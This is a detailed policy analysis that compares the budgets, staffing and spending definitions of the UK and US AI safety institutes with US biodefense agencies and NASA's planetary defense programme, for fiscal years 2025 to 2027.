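- OSIRIS-APEX, a NASA spacecraft on its way to the asteroid Apophis, had $20.0m in FY2026 from another part of the planetary science budget. The administration had proposed cancelling it.
- NASA pays for much of its general administration, computing and engineering support from a separate account, which had $3,000.0m in FY2026. Some of this supports planetary defense, much as DSIT's overheads supported AISI.

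The budget line also pays the full running costs of the infrared telescope in Hawaii, which astronomers use to study planets and stars as well. Removing part of that cost would make little difference to the total.

NASA's budget also excludes European spending. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft, launched in October 2024 to examine the asteroid that DART hit, cost about €360m. Hera will measure the crater and the asteroid's mass, which scientists need to work out how well DART's results apply to other asteroids. Its cost belongs in an estimate of world spending on planetary defense, but not in a comparison of US government programmes. European governments also fund their own asteroid surveys and send measurements to the Minor Planet Center, so NASA benefits from observations it did not pay for.

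## Counting staff

The five bodies are closer in staff than in budget. BARDA had 268 full-time staff for FY2026. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by spring 2026, plus an unknown number of others, and CAISI probably could not have paid for more than about 50 people. BARDA's budget line is about a hundred times CAISI's, but most of BARDA's money goes to companies.

### Choosing what to count

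The US government usually reports staff as full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full-time for a year, or two people each working half-time. Press releases tend to give the number of people in post on a particular day, which can be quite different from FTE when an organisation is growing. A team that grows steadily from 60 to 100 people over a year has 100 in post at the end but has used 80 FTE. On a £66m budget, that is £660,000 per person in post or £825,000 per FTE.

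The best date for this comparison is 31 March 2026, the last day of the UK's 2025–26 financial year and the midpoint of US FY2026. A staff count from around that date can be matched to both countries' budgets for those years.

The harder decision is whom to count besides ordinary employees. This report counts people as staff of the body that directs their daily work, regardless of who pays them, but it counts contractors separately.

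| Type of worker | Who usually pays them | Treatment here |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The body itself | Included |
| Contractor's employee | The contractor | Separate, even where they work in the same office |
| Secondee from a university or company | Often the home employer, which the body may reimburse | Included at the body where they work |
| Fellow | The body, a university or a charity | Included if the body directs their work |
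| Staff lent by another agency | Often the lending agency | Included at the borrowing body |

Official counts mostly include only people on the agency's own payroll. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for example, a US agency can borrow a university researcher for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The researcher can stay on the university's payroll while the agency reimburses the cost, so a centre that relies on such loans has more people at work than its FTE figure includes. Excluding contractors is also a compromise, because some do the same work as civil servants. Including them would add thousands of factory and laboratory workers to BARDA and NASA, and nobody publishes a total.

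### AISI

Emran Mian wrote in DSIT's annual report for the year to 31 March 2026 that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff. The report came out in July, so the figure may date from slightly after March. Mian did not define "technical", but the word presumably covers the researchers and engineers who build and run tests.

AISI's total headcount is missing. Besides its technical staff, of whom there are at least 100, it would include managers, policy advisers, grant managers, and security and recruitment staff. The total would be at least 150 if AISI had one of these other staff for every two technical staff, and at least 200 if it had equal numbers of each. Either ratio is plausible, since AISI briefs ministers and runs several grant funds as well as testing models.

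Some staff are hard to assign to a single body. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so an FTE count would have to divide her time between the two jobs. DSIT brought in outside experts through an exchange programme. If any of them worked at AISI while a university or company paid them, a payroll count would leave them out.

### CAISI and the claim of a threefold gap

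There is no official headcount for CAISI either. The best-known press estimate comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), which says AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The article doesn't give either headcount or a source for the staff comparison. It argues for a stronger CAISI, which is a reason to check the figure before repeating it.

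CAISI's budget gives a rough upper limit on its staff. NIST wants 34 new posts for the centre in FY2027, and its costing implies a full-year salary of about $144,000 per post, or about $200,000 with benefits. At that rate, CAISI's $10m would pay for 50 people if it spent nothing on computing, travel or contracts. If it spent half the money on salaries and benefits, it would employ 25.

| Share of CAISI's $10m spent on pay | CAISI staff | Staff AISI needs for the claim to hold |
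|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | More than 75 |
| 66% | 33 | More than 99 |
| 80% | 40 | More than 120 |
| 100% | 50 | More than 150 |

AISI's technical staff alone are enough to support the claim in the first two rows. In the last row, AISI would also need about 50 other employees, which it quite likely has. The claim is therefore probably right, although this test cannot show whether the true ratio is three, four or six.

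CAISI could have more staff than the limit if NIST lends it people from other teams and pays them from other parts of NIST's budget. Transformer reports that CAISI also has a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which raises its funds to about $15m this year and the limit to 75 people. That fund normally pays for government IT upgrades, so the loan is more likely to buy computer systems than salaries. If all of the loan went on pay, AISI would need more than 225 staff to exceed three times CAISI's limit.

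A common mistake would be to compare AISI's technical staff with all of CAISI's staff, which would understate AISI's relative size. If AISI had 100 technical staff and 150 staff in total, and CAISI had 40 staff in total, the ratio would be 2.5 counting only AISI's technical staff and 3.75 counting everyone.

### BARDA

ASPR lists 268 FTE for BARDA in both FY2025 and FY2026, made up of 260 civilians and eight uniformed officers. BARDA's other two budget lines, Project BioShield and pandemic influenza, have no staff of their own, so the same staff appear to manage all three.

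The FY2027 columns list no staff for BARDA because ASPR wants to pay its employees from a new management line. That line has 734 FTE, exactly the sum of BARDA's 268 and the staff of six other programmes and offices. Anyone comparing the two years could mistake this change for a mass layoff.

BARDA's figure of 268 looks more like a staffing plan than a count of people at work. ASPR reports a total of 950 FTE for FY2025, FY2026 and FY2027 alike, although it proposes to close several programmes. Actual staff numbers rarely stay that constant, since people leave and posts stand empty. The figure is good enough for comparing agencies whose budgets differ by factors of ten or more, but it would be a poor guide to whether BARDA grew or shrank during 2026.

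Counting contractors could also make a large difference to ASPR's staff total. In FY2026 ASPR expects to spend $211.8m on pay and benefits and $700m on "advisory and assistance services", a category that includes outside professional help. If a tenth of the $700m paid for support workers at $250,000 a year each, ASPR would have 280 of them, more than all of BARDA's own staff. ASPR does not say how many such workers it has or which programmes they support.

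### DTRA

DTRA has both civilian and military staff, and the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, counts them differently. Its *Defense Manpower Profile Report* (2026) defines civilians as people on the department's direct payroll, plus some foreign workers hired through host governments. The department estimates that agencies and offices outside the armed services will have 230,734 civilians in FY2026. It counts these agencies' military staff in the totals for the Army, Navy and other services, and reports contractors in a separate inventory.

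A soldier working at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) counts toward the Army's staff total. The Army probably also pays the soldier's salary, since none of the six appropriations in DTRA's financial report is for military pay. If so, DTRA's FY2025 cost of $1.9bn leaves out part of the cost of its workforce.

A total for the whole agency is missing. A DTRA (2026) fact sheet, updated in January, lists 392 military personnel and federal civilians in the agency's research and development arm. This count is based on where people work, so it fits the rule used here better than the department-wide figures do.

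The count of 392 staff covers only part of DTRA, so dividing the whole agency's cost by it would overstate the cost per person, even though the result, $4.9m, looks plausible for a contracting agency.

### NASA's planetary defense programme

The Planetary Defense Coordination Office at NASA headquarters is small, but this report has no figure for its headcount or for the total number of people who work on the programme.

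Most of those people work elsewhere. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California manages NEO Surveyor, and BAE Systems builds the spacecraft. The laboratory's employees are not federal staff, because the California Institute of Technology runs it under a contract with NASA. The universities of Arizona and Hawaii run the main ground-based surveys and pay their astronomers largely from NASA grants.

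A hypothetical example shows how much it matters which staff are counted. If half of NEO Surveyor's $300m for FY2026 paid for labour, at $300,000 per person per year, it would support 500 full-time workers. If the headquarters office had ten people, an official count of that office alone would miss 98 per cent of the 510 workers. Dividing the programme's $340m by ten would give $34m per person, compared with $0.7m if all 510 were counted.

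AISI also supports outside researchers, on a smaller scale, through grants to universities. Those researchers don't count as AISI staff here, just as a vaccine company's scientists don't count as BARDA staff.

### Budget per person

The table divides each body's money by the staff figures above.

| Body | Money | Staff | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, own line | $1,050m, FY2026 | 268 FTE | $3.9m |
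| BARDA, all three lines | $2,208m, FY2026 | 268 FTE | $8.2m |
| DTRA, research account | $637.8m, FY2025 | 392 people in research and development | About $1.6m |
| AISI | £66m, 2025–26 | More than 100 | Less than £660,000 |
| CAISI | $10m, FY2026 | **Missing**, probably 50 or fewer | Probably $200,000 or more |
| NASA's planetary defense line | About $340m, FY2026 | **Missing** | **Missing** |

The AISI figure is an upper limit because the institute's total staff is larger than its technical staff. With 200 people it would be £330,000. The CAISI figure is a lower limit and not very informative, since it repeats the estimated cost of employing one person. Transformer's two ratios are more informative. If AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many people, it has less than twice as much money per person.

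DTRA's research figure is the roughest. Other parts of the agency may use some of the research account, and the research staff also manage science money from the separate Chemical and Biological Defense Program. The appropriation comes from its FY2025 financial report, and the headcount is from a few months later. DTRA received $1,760.5m in total in FY2025.

A large budget per employee mostly shows that an agency passes its money on to others. ASPR's pay costs, for example, are 5.7 per cent of its FY2026 budget. BARDA's $3.9m per person does not mean that its employees are better paid or equipped than AISI's, or that they do more. A contract manager at BARDA may oversee a clinical trial costing tens of millions of dollars, while a researcher at AISI may spend a month testing one model at little cost beyond a salary and some computing time.

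This is clearer without the money for contracts. BARDA's salaries and expenses come to $105.7m, or about $394,000 per FTE, which is too much to be pay alone. If pay and benefits averaged about $223,000 per FTE, as they do across ASPR, they would total $59.8m, and the other $45.9m would be for rent, IT, travel and similar support.

NIST's plans for CAISI imply a similar amount. Allowing for first-year vacancies, the 34 new posts equal 25.5 FTE. The $16.1m increase is about $630,000 per FTE, or about $400,000 without the $5.9m for outside contracts and grants. The close match is partly luck, because NIST's figure includes equipment and BARDA's includes rent for an existing office. Still, running a specialist government team seems to cost about the same in both places, and the difference is in how much money each team gives to others.

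Budget per person is a poor measure of efficiency. If Congress doubled BARDA's contract funding without adding staff, money per person would almost double, and the agency would look either more productive or more wasteful depending on the reader's view. The ratio is useful for judging capacity. An agency whose money per person rises quickly may struggle to check what its contractors do, and one with very little money per person may lack the computing power its researchers need to run tests.

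### Pay and short postings

CAISI and AISI recruit from the same small group of people as the companies whose models they test. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Jay Obernolte that the government struggles to recruit the experts it needs for testing because they could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He said CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

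Government pay is far below that of leading AI companies, which advertise research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars a year, before any shares. The posts that NIST wants to fill would pay an average of about $144,000. ASPR pays staff on the main federal scale an average of $163,104 by its own figure, or about $155,000 if its salary total is divided by the number of posts, even though 88 per cent of those posts are in the top three of the scale's 15 grades. AISI has tried to narrow the gap by adding an allowance to civil service pay, and its adverts in 2025 offered technical staff up to about £145,000.

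More money for CAISI would not close this gap by itself. NIST could hire more people, but federal pay rules, with few exceptions, limit what it can offer each of them. The centre has still attracted some prominent researchers, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Some experts evidently accept lower pay for work they consider important, but a centre several times larger might not find enough of them.

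Kratsios's answer was to have talented people come for "tours of duty", serving in government for a limited period and then returning to their careers. A researcher who would refuse a permanent pay cut may accept one for two years, and someone who has just left a company knows how the latest models work. The centre must also recruit constantly. A team of 40 whose members stay two years on average must replace 20 people a year. If each post stays empty for four months, about a sixth of the team is missing at any time. With an average stay of four years, the share falls to a twelfth.

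Short postings can also create conflicts of interest. Someone who expects to return to an AI company has a reason to avoid upsetting it while testing its models. Rules on selling shares and recusal reduce the problem, but a small centre loses a lot of capacity if several staff have to recuse themselves from an evaluation.

H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in law, might help recruitment more through stability than through money. Transformer suggests that a permanent legal basis could help attract talent, and the centre's recent history makes this plausible.

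### CAISI's directors

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre and removed him after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that Fall was the third head of the centre to leave in about a year and that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent director. The head of NIST was serving as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which also reported other departures. An acting director with a second job counts as less than one person in a full-time-equivalent (FTE) total.

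The circumstances of Burns's removal may matter more for hiring than the number of changes. Straight Arrow News attributed it to his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer attributed it partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. It is reasonable to worry that a director who recently worked for a company could favour it, or appear to. But most people who have built the most advanced models did so at a handful of companies. If a past job at one of them can end an appointment within days, candidates from that company have good reason not to apply. Requiring directors to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer would address the concern and exclude fewer people.

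### Who pays CAISI's staff and who directs them

The centre's reporting lines changed over the same months. The October report about moving three senior CAISI officials to the White House, relayed by CNA, also said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns left and Fall arrived. The three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

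The plan's effect on the figures depends on who pays the three. If they stay on NIST's payroll, CAISI's official staff and costs do not change, although part of its $10m then pays for people who take instructions from the White House. If the White House offices pay them, CAISI's official count falls by three and it has money to replace them. At about $200,000 each, the three would cost roughly $0.6m, or 6 per cent of the centre's budget, though senior officials probably cost more.

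Under the rule used here, the three are counted with CAISI as long as they mainly run its testing, and with the White House if they move to general AI policy. The informal arrangement that ABC News described is harder to classify because it involves no formal transfer, so staffing tables would not show the change. The testers could keep their jobs, salaries and offices while someone else decided which models they test and whether the public sees the results.

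ABC News reported that critics of the arrangement worry the White House could alter or hold back findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, in which case CAISI's budget and headcount would rise while its independence fell.

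## Putting the budgets on one scale

For FY2026, CAISI had up to $10m, NASA's planetary defense line about $340m and BARDA's own line $1,050m. AISI's budget for the same twelve months was worth about $84.5m. DTRA received about $1,760m in FY2025. BARDA's line was 105 times CAISI's maximum and about 12 times AISI's budget.

| Body | Starting figure | Conversion | FY2026 in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
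| CAISI | Congress's maximum of $10m | None | $10m |
| AISI | £66m for 2025–26, £60m for 2026–27 | Half of each makes £63m; multiply by 1.342 | $84.5m |
| Planetary defense | $300m for NEO Surveyor, about $40m for other work | Add the two | About $340m |
| BARDA, own line | $1,050m | None | $1,050m |
| DTRA | $1,760.5m for FY2025 | None; the figure is a year old | About $1,760m |

The DTRA row uses the agency's appropriation of $1,760.5m instead of its FY2025 cost of $1,935.5m, because every other row records money that a government provided. The row keeps this older figure, labelled as such, because Congress does not raise budgets automatically. Adding 3 per cent for inflation would give an FY2026 figure of $1,813m that Congress had not voted for.

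The planetary defense figure comes from a year near the spending peak, and the programme's average is about $180m.

### Pounds and dollars

The exchange rate, about $1.342 to the pound, comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted AISI's extra £120m into $161m on 25 October 2026. An average over FY2026 would be better, since the year had ended by then, but it would probably make little difference. Each one-cent change in the rate moves AISI's figure by $0.63m, so any rate from $1.25 to $1.40 would put it between $79m and $88m.

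The market exchange rate gives the number of dollars a bank would exchange for £63m, but it doesn't account for many things being cheaper in Britain. Economists adjust for this with *purchasing power parity*, a rate that compares prices in the two countries. If the same basket of goods costs £100 in Britain and $145 in the US, the parity rate is $1.45 to the pound. At that rate, which is assumed but close to recent estimates, AISI's £63m would be worth $91.4m, 8 per cent more than at the market rate.

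The better conversion rate depends on what AISI buys. Purchasing power parity is fairer for salaries and rent, which it pays in Britain, but it probably buys much of its computing at world prices, for which the market rate is more appropriate. If a third of the budget went on computing and similar goods, combining the two rates would give about $89m.

Parity rates also reflect prices across the whole economy, including haircuts and housing, and AI researchers' pay may not follow the general pattern. The top salary in AISI's 2025 adverts, about £145,000, is $195,000 at the market rate, while CAISI's planned posts average about $144,000. A maximum and an average aren't directly comparable, but these figures are no evidence that the British institute pays its specialists less. The ratios below therefore mainly use the market rate, with parity as an alternative.

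### Different years and multi-year sums

The £63m figure for AISI is the average of its allocations for the two UK financial years that overlap US FY2026, which assumes even spending through the year. This assumption has little effect, because using either UK year alone would change the result by less than 5 per cent.

Inflation affects the trend in AISI's budget, though not comparisons within a single year. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expects consumer prices to rise by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, with inflation returning to 2 per cent only in 2028, according to LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026). At 3.1 per cent, AISI would have needed £68m in 2026–27 to match its £66m of the year before, so its £60m was a cut of about 12 per cent in real terms. By 2029–30, £60m would buy what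 about £55.8m buys in 2026–27.

Those estimates are slightly rough because they apply calendar-year inflation to financial years. Consumer prices are also a poor guide to AISI's costs at the moment, since household energy bills account for much of the forecast rise. The Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2024) adjusts NASA's budgets with a price index for the whole economy, and the British equivalent would suit AISI better than consumer prices.

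Comparing a multi-year total with an annual budget causes much larger errors than ignoring inflation. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, mentions the £240m that AISI got in 2025, its annual budget of about £66m, and the $10m a year that its US equivalent, CAISI, gets. The £240m covers four years, so comparing it with CAISI's $10m gives a ratio of 32 to 1 after converting pounds to dollars, four times the ratio for a single year.

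HM Treasury did not state a period for AISI's additional £120m, though in the same announcement it awarded the AI Economics Institute £23m over three years. If AISI's money is spread over three years from April 2027, the institute would have £80m (about $107m) for US FY2027, with half the year at an annual rate of £60m and half at £100m. If it is spread over four years from April 2026, the institute would have £90m (about $121m).

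Next year's ratio depends more on CAISI's budget than on this choice. With $107m, AISI would have four times CAISI's budget if Congress granted the full $27m request, and almost eleven times if Congress kept CAISI at $10m. Using the four-year version instead of the three-year one would raise those ratios only to about 4.5 and 12.

### Three kinds of share

Dividing a budget by a larger total makes countries and agencies of different sizes easier to compare, but the result depends heavily on which total is used.

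| Body | Share of parent body | Share of public spending, per million | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.5% of NIST | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| AISI | 0.4% of DSIT's planned research budget, 2026–30 | £41 | £0.90 ($1.21) |
| Planetary defense | 1.4% of NASA (NEO Surveyor alone, 1.2%) | $46 | $1.00 |
| BARDA, own line | 28% of ASPR | $142 | $3.09 |
| DTRA, FY2025 | About 0.2% of the Defense Department | $251 | $5.18 |

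A programme's share of its parent body's budget shows how much it matters to that body. CAISI's $10m is 0.54 per cent of NIST's $1.85bn, so the head of NIST could double it without much effect on the rest of the agency. BARDA's $1,050m is more than a quarter of the $3,692.6m in ASPR's operating plan, and the three budget lines that BARDA manages make up 60 per cent of the plan, so the head of ASPR has to make decisions about BARDA.

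DSIT (2025) planned to spend £58.5bn on research from 2026–27 to 2029–30, of which AISI's £240m is 0.41 per cent. The department had itemised only £55.4bn of that at the time, and AISI's share of the itemised amount is 0.43 per cent. AISI's annual share of itemised spending falls from 0.50 per cent in 2025–26 to 0.42 per cent in 2029–30.

For NASA, the nearest total is the $24,875m that Congress provided in FY2024. The FY2026 comparison uses the same total because NASA's budget has stayed close to $25bn. Planetary defense was about 0.7 per cent of NASA's budget in FY2019. By FY2024, based on the Congressional Research Service's totals, it was 1.2 per cent of NASA's budget and about a ninth of the planetary science budget.

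DTRA's share is approximate because the Defense Department's total depends on which activities are counted. It ranges from 0.22 per cent of an $800bn total to 0.16 per cent of a $1.1 trillion total.

These shares are useful within one organisation but misleading between countries. CAISI and AISI have almost equal shares, although AISI has more than eight times as much money, because DSIT's research budget is much larger than NIST's. Reorganisations also change the shares. When AISI left DSIT in July 2026, its share of its parent changed without any change in its work. The House bill to establish CAISI in law calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, possibly as a standalone agency within the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. If CAISI became a standalone agency, its share would rise to 100 per cent on the same $10m budget.

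### Shares of public spending and spending per person

These budgets can be compared as shares of national public spending. US federal spending was $7.40 trillion in FY2026 and $7.01 trillion in FY2025, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report on Treasury figures. CAISI's budget was $1.35 per million dollars of FY2026 spending. For Britain, OBR's *Brief guide to the public finances* (2026) forecasts public spending of £1,449bn in 2026–27, of which AISI's £60m is £41 per million pounds.

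As a share of public spending, AISI's budget is about 31 times CAISI's. It is close to the US share for planetary defense in FY2026, $46 per million, and well above the $24 per million that the programme's average of $180m would give. These comparisons need no exchange rate, because each share divides pounds by pounds or dollars by dollars.

However, the British total covers the whole public sector, including local councils, while the American one leaves out what states, counties and cities spend from their own revenue. If that spending came to $3.5 trillion, including it would lower CAISI's share to about $0.92 per million and planetary defense's to $31. AISI's share would then be larger than planetary defense's and 45 times CAISI's.

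Shares of total spending can also fall even when no programme is cut. Federal spending rose by $386bn in FY2026, and $144bn of that came from the growing cost of government debt. CAISI's ceiling stayed at $10m, so its share fell from $1.43 to $1.35 per million dollars of federal spending. BARDA's funding rose by 3.4 per cent, more slowly than total spending, so its share fell from $145 to $142 per million.

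Using rounded populations of 340 million for the US and 70 million for the UK, CAISI costs about 3 cents per American a year and AISI costs about 90 pence per Briton. The OBR's figures imply about 29 million UK households, which would make AISI's cost about £2 per household.

Cost per resident suits programmes whose costs grow with the population, such as a stockpile with a vaccine dose for each person. It suits AI testing less well, because testing a model for dangerous hacking skills takes the same work in a country of 7 million people as in one of 340 million, and a finding by AISI can protect Americans as well as Britons. Planetary defense is similar, since a telescope costs the same however many people it protects. A testing body's budget in dollars is therefore a better guide to what it can do than its cost per resident, which is more useful for judging how much voters are willing to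 pay.

### One-eighth or almost six times

Two published comparisons of the AI bodies' budgets disagree. The Associated Press reported, in a November 2026 story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's $10m a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In July, Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. Neither showed its calculation, and the Associated Press did not give a British figure, so any explanation for the difference has to be inferred from figures that would fit.

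The comparison may use unconverted pounds, different UK years, or a different budget for CAISI. The table covers all the combinations, including NIST's figure of $11m and the $15m that CAISI has with one year of its Technology Modernization Fund loan.

| AISI's budget | Divided by $10m | Divided by $11m | Divided by $15m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60m, not converted | 6.00 | 5.45 | 4.00 |
| £66m, not converted | 6.60 | 6.00 | 4.40 |
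| £60m, converted to $80.5m | 8.05 | 7.32 | 5.37 |
| £66m, converted to $88.6m | 8.86 | 8.05 | 5.90 |

The Associated Press almost certainly converted the pounds to dollars, because no ratio in the unconverted rows is above 6.6. The best match is £60m, AISI's allocation for 2026–27. Converting £66m to dollars and dividing by $11m fits equally well, but the story uses $10m for CAISI. The story seems to have left out the £120m promised two weeks earlier. Adding a quarter of that sum to the current year would make AISI's budget about twelve times CAISI's.

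The closest match for "almost six times" is £66m, converted to dollars, against $15m. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that Transformer put CAISI's funding at about $15m in the same article. The £66m figure is older, but Mint still quoted it as AISI's annual budget in September. The result does not depend on the exact exchange rate in July, since any rate between $1.25 and $1.36 to the pound gives a ratio between 5.5 and 6.

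The comparison may still have used pounds without converting them to dollars. Both £60m against $10m and £66m against $11m give exactly six. But someone who got exactly six would have had little reason to write "almost", and Transformer's article doesn't mention the $11m figure.

If this reading is right, the change in CAISI's base figure accounts for more than the whole gap. Replacing $10m with $15m lowers the ratio from 8.05 to 5.37. Replacing £60m with £66m then raises it to 5.90, so the choice of year offsets part of the drop.

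Both claims are defensible, but they compare different sums. The one-eighth figure compares what each government regularly sets aside. The "almost six times" figure compares the money available to each body in one year, but unevenly, because it includes CAISI's loan and not AISI's use of national supercomputers. If CAISI has to repay the loan out of later budgets, the loan mostly brings spending forward rather than increasing it. On the like-for-like FY2026 figures, AISI had about 8.5 times CAISI's budget.

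### How far the ratios move

The next table gives each ratio based on the main figures, then the lowest and highest ratios under reasonable alternatives. The alternative for CAISI is $15m. AISI ranges from $80.5m (£60m at the market rate) to $95.7m (£66m at the assumed parity rate). BARDA's high figure is $2,208m, which covers all three of its lines. DTRA's low figure is about $244m, for its biological and chemical work with partner countries, and its high figure is its full FY2025 cost. The low figure for planetary defense is the $180m average.

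| Ratio | Main figures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI to CAISI | 8.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Planetary defense to CAISI | 34 | 12 | 34 |
| BARDA to CAISI | 105 | 70 | 221 |
| DTRA to CAISI | 176 | 16 | 194 |
| Planetary defense to AISI | 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| BARDA to AISI | 12 | 11 | 27 |
| DTRA to AISI | 21 | 2.5 | 24 |

The ratio of 105 to 1 between BARDA and CAISI falls to 95 with NIST's figure of $11m and to 70 with the loan, and none of the alternatives brings it near 10. It could easily be higher. If the centre committed only 75 per cent of its maximum, the rate for all of NIST's AI work in FY2025, the ratio would be 140. Adding the Strategic National Stockpile to BARDA's three lines would make it 321, although BARDA doesn't run the stockpile.

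The ratios with DTRA are the least reliable. They vary by a factor of about ten, depending almost entirely on which DTRA work counts as relevant. DTRA as a whole has 176 times CAISI's budget, but the budget for its biological and chemical partnership programmes is only two and a half to three times AISI's.

The exchange rate and the year chosen affect the comparison much less than which programs are counted. Switching from the market rate to purchasing power parity raises AISI's figure by 8 per cent, and changing the UK year moves it by 5 per cent. Including Project BioShield and pandemic influenza more than doubles BARDA's budget.

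Counting only BARDA's $105.7m of salaries and expenses would shrink the BARDA ratio far more than any choice in the table. That amount is about 11 times CAISI's entire budget and 1.25 times AISI's. It is a poor measure of what the US spends on biodefense, but it is the better figure for comparing the size of the government team each country has paid for.

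## Deciding what counts as safety spending

AI safety funding in FY2026 was about $95m if only the British and American testing institutes count, and well over $1bn if charities and AI companies' own work count too. The biodefense figure also rises with a broader definition, from $1,050m for BARDA's own budget line to at least $6.9bn of US public money. A ratio between the two fields means little unless both definitions are similarly broad.

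### Three definitions and a test

Most uses of the phrase "AI safety spending" fit one of three definitions:

- **Narrow:** the budget of a government's dedicated institute.
- **Middle:** all public money whose stated purpose is to reduce serious harm from AI, whichever department holds it.
- **Broad:** the middle definition plus grants from charitable funders and AI companies' spending on their own safety work.

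The narrow definition is the easiest to check, but the total it gives depends on how a government organises itself. France's network of existing bodies would count as zero spending. If Britain moved AISI's grant funds to another research funder, the narrow figure would fall even if the same researchers got the same money.

The middle definition avoids that problem but requires a judgement about each programme's purpose, and governments often describe one programme as having several. A useful test is whether the programme would still have a reason to exist if AI systems posed no danger. AISI would have very little left to do, while a programme that uses AI to design vaccines would continue.

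This test classifies spending by why a government pays for it, because classifying by results would make the categories overlap too much to compare. A new vaccine would save lives in an outbreak that a terrorist started with an AI model's help, whatever the government's reason for funding it, so most of BARDA's budget would count as AI safety spending. So would much of what governments spend on hospitals and computer security.

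### Public money outside the institutes

NIST's $45m of AI work outside CAISI includes developing ways to measure how accurate, reliable and secure AI systems are. Some of this work reduces the risk of serious harm, but much of it helps companies adopt AI with confidence, and NIST would probably do that part anyway. No published figure splits the two, so under the middle definition anywhere from zero to $45m could count as safety spending, which puts the US public total between $10m and $55m.

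Tests of whether AI can help hackers are easier to classify. They would be pointless if AI couldn't help hackers, so they count as safety spending under all three definitions, and the institutes' budgets already cover them.

Spending on cyber defence is harder to classify. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £60m for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, and £70m for a centre that will use AI tools to search critical infrastructure for weaknesses. AI has made both projects more urgent, as the PHP flaws showed that same week, but the £130m falls outside the middle definition. Hackers attacked British networks long before they had AI models, and a government with no worries about AI would still want better defences. The £40m National Agentic Security Unit falls inside the definition because it exists to deal with AI agents that go rogue.

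The Laboratory for AI Security Research is a borderline case. It started with £8.22m (about $11m) of government money and was meant to make Britain more resilient to cyber attacks and support economic growth, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, several universities and AISI. The money was an opening round with no stated period, so counting all of it in one year gives an upper limit.

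AISI's Alignment Project, which mixes public and private money, is backing some 60 research projects, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced. The grants pass the test easily. The difficulty is who provides the money:

- AISI's own contribution comes out of its budget, so the narrow figure already includes it.
- OpenAI's £5.6m counts only under the broad definition, as company spending.
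- The universities that carry out the research add nothing to the total, although their accounts will show the grants as income.

Someone who adds the whole fund to AISI's budget, then adds OpenAI's safety spending and the universities' safety research, could count the same £5.6m three times. Counting money only where it originates avoids this.

For FY2026, the middle definition gives the UK and US together between $94.5m and about $150m. The lower figure is AISI plus CAISI, and the higher one adds NIST's $45m and the $11m for the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Neither includes AI safety grants from general research funders such as the US National Science Foundation, for which a total is missing.

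### The British biosecurity package

The largest disputed item is the £165m National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which HM Treasury announced without saying how many years it covers. The total includes £65m for monitoring disease and developing medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and BARDA fund that kind of work, which ordinarily counts as biodefense.

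The other £100m is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* gives two reasons for the lab. AI can speed up the development of medicines, and increasingly capable AI systems could also make it easier to cause biological harm. The lab's first projects mainly address the first reason, aiming to detect new threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. A government would want these even if no AI model could help anyone make a weapon.

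The lab therefore counts as biodefense under the test, though this could change if it starts testing what AI models can do in the wrong hands, as CAISI does. Politically, the lab may exist because of fears about AI, and its remit arguably includes biological risks that AI makes worse. An analyst who counts it as AI safety for these reasons should also count part of BARDA's budget, because BARDA's "threat-agnostic" products would also help against a pathogen designed with AI.

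Press reports classed the lab, and often the whole October package, as AI safety spending. The Straits Times included the lab in plans to expand AI safety funding. A Reuters story on CNA was headlined *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, a figure that covered the whole package, including a chip design academy.

| Part of the October package | Amount | Middle definition |
|---|---|---|
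| AISI | £120m | Counts |
| Cyber defence projects | £130m | Does not count |
| Biosecurity initiative | £165m | Does not count |
| Investment, procurement, chips, economics, a prize and local projects | £206m | Almost none counts |
| Total | £621m | £120m, or 19 per cent |

"Almost none" allows for the £60m procurement scheme, which will pay for some work on AI security and assurance as well as healthcare.

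Double counting can also happen when a biosecurity program includes AI safety work. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list reducing the risk that people use AI to develop bioweapons among the successes of the country's Biological Security Strategy. If that refers to model testing, separate totals for biological security and AI safety could both include the same tests.

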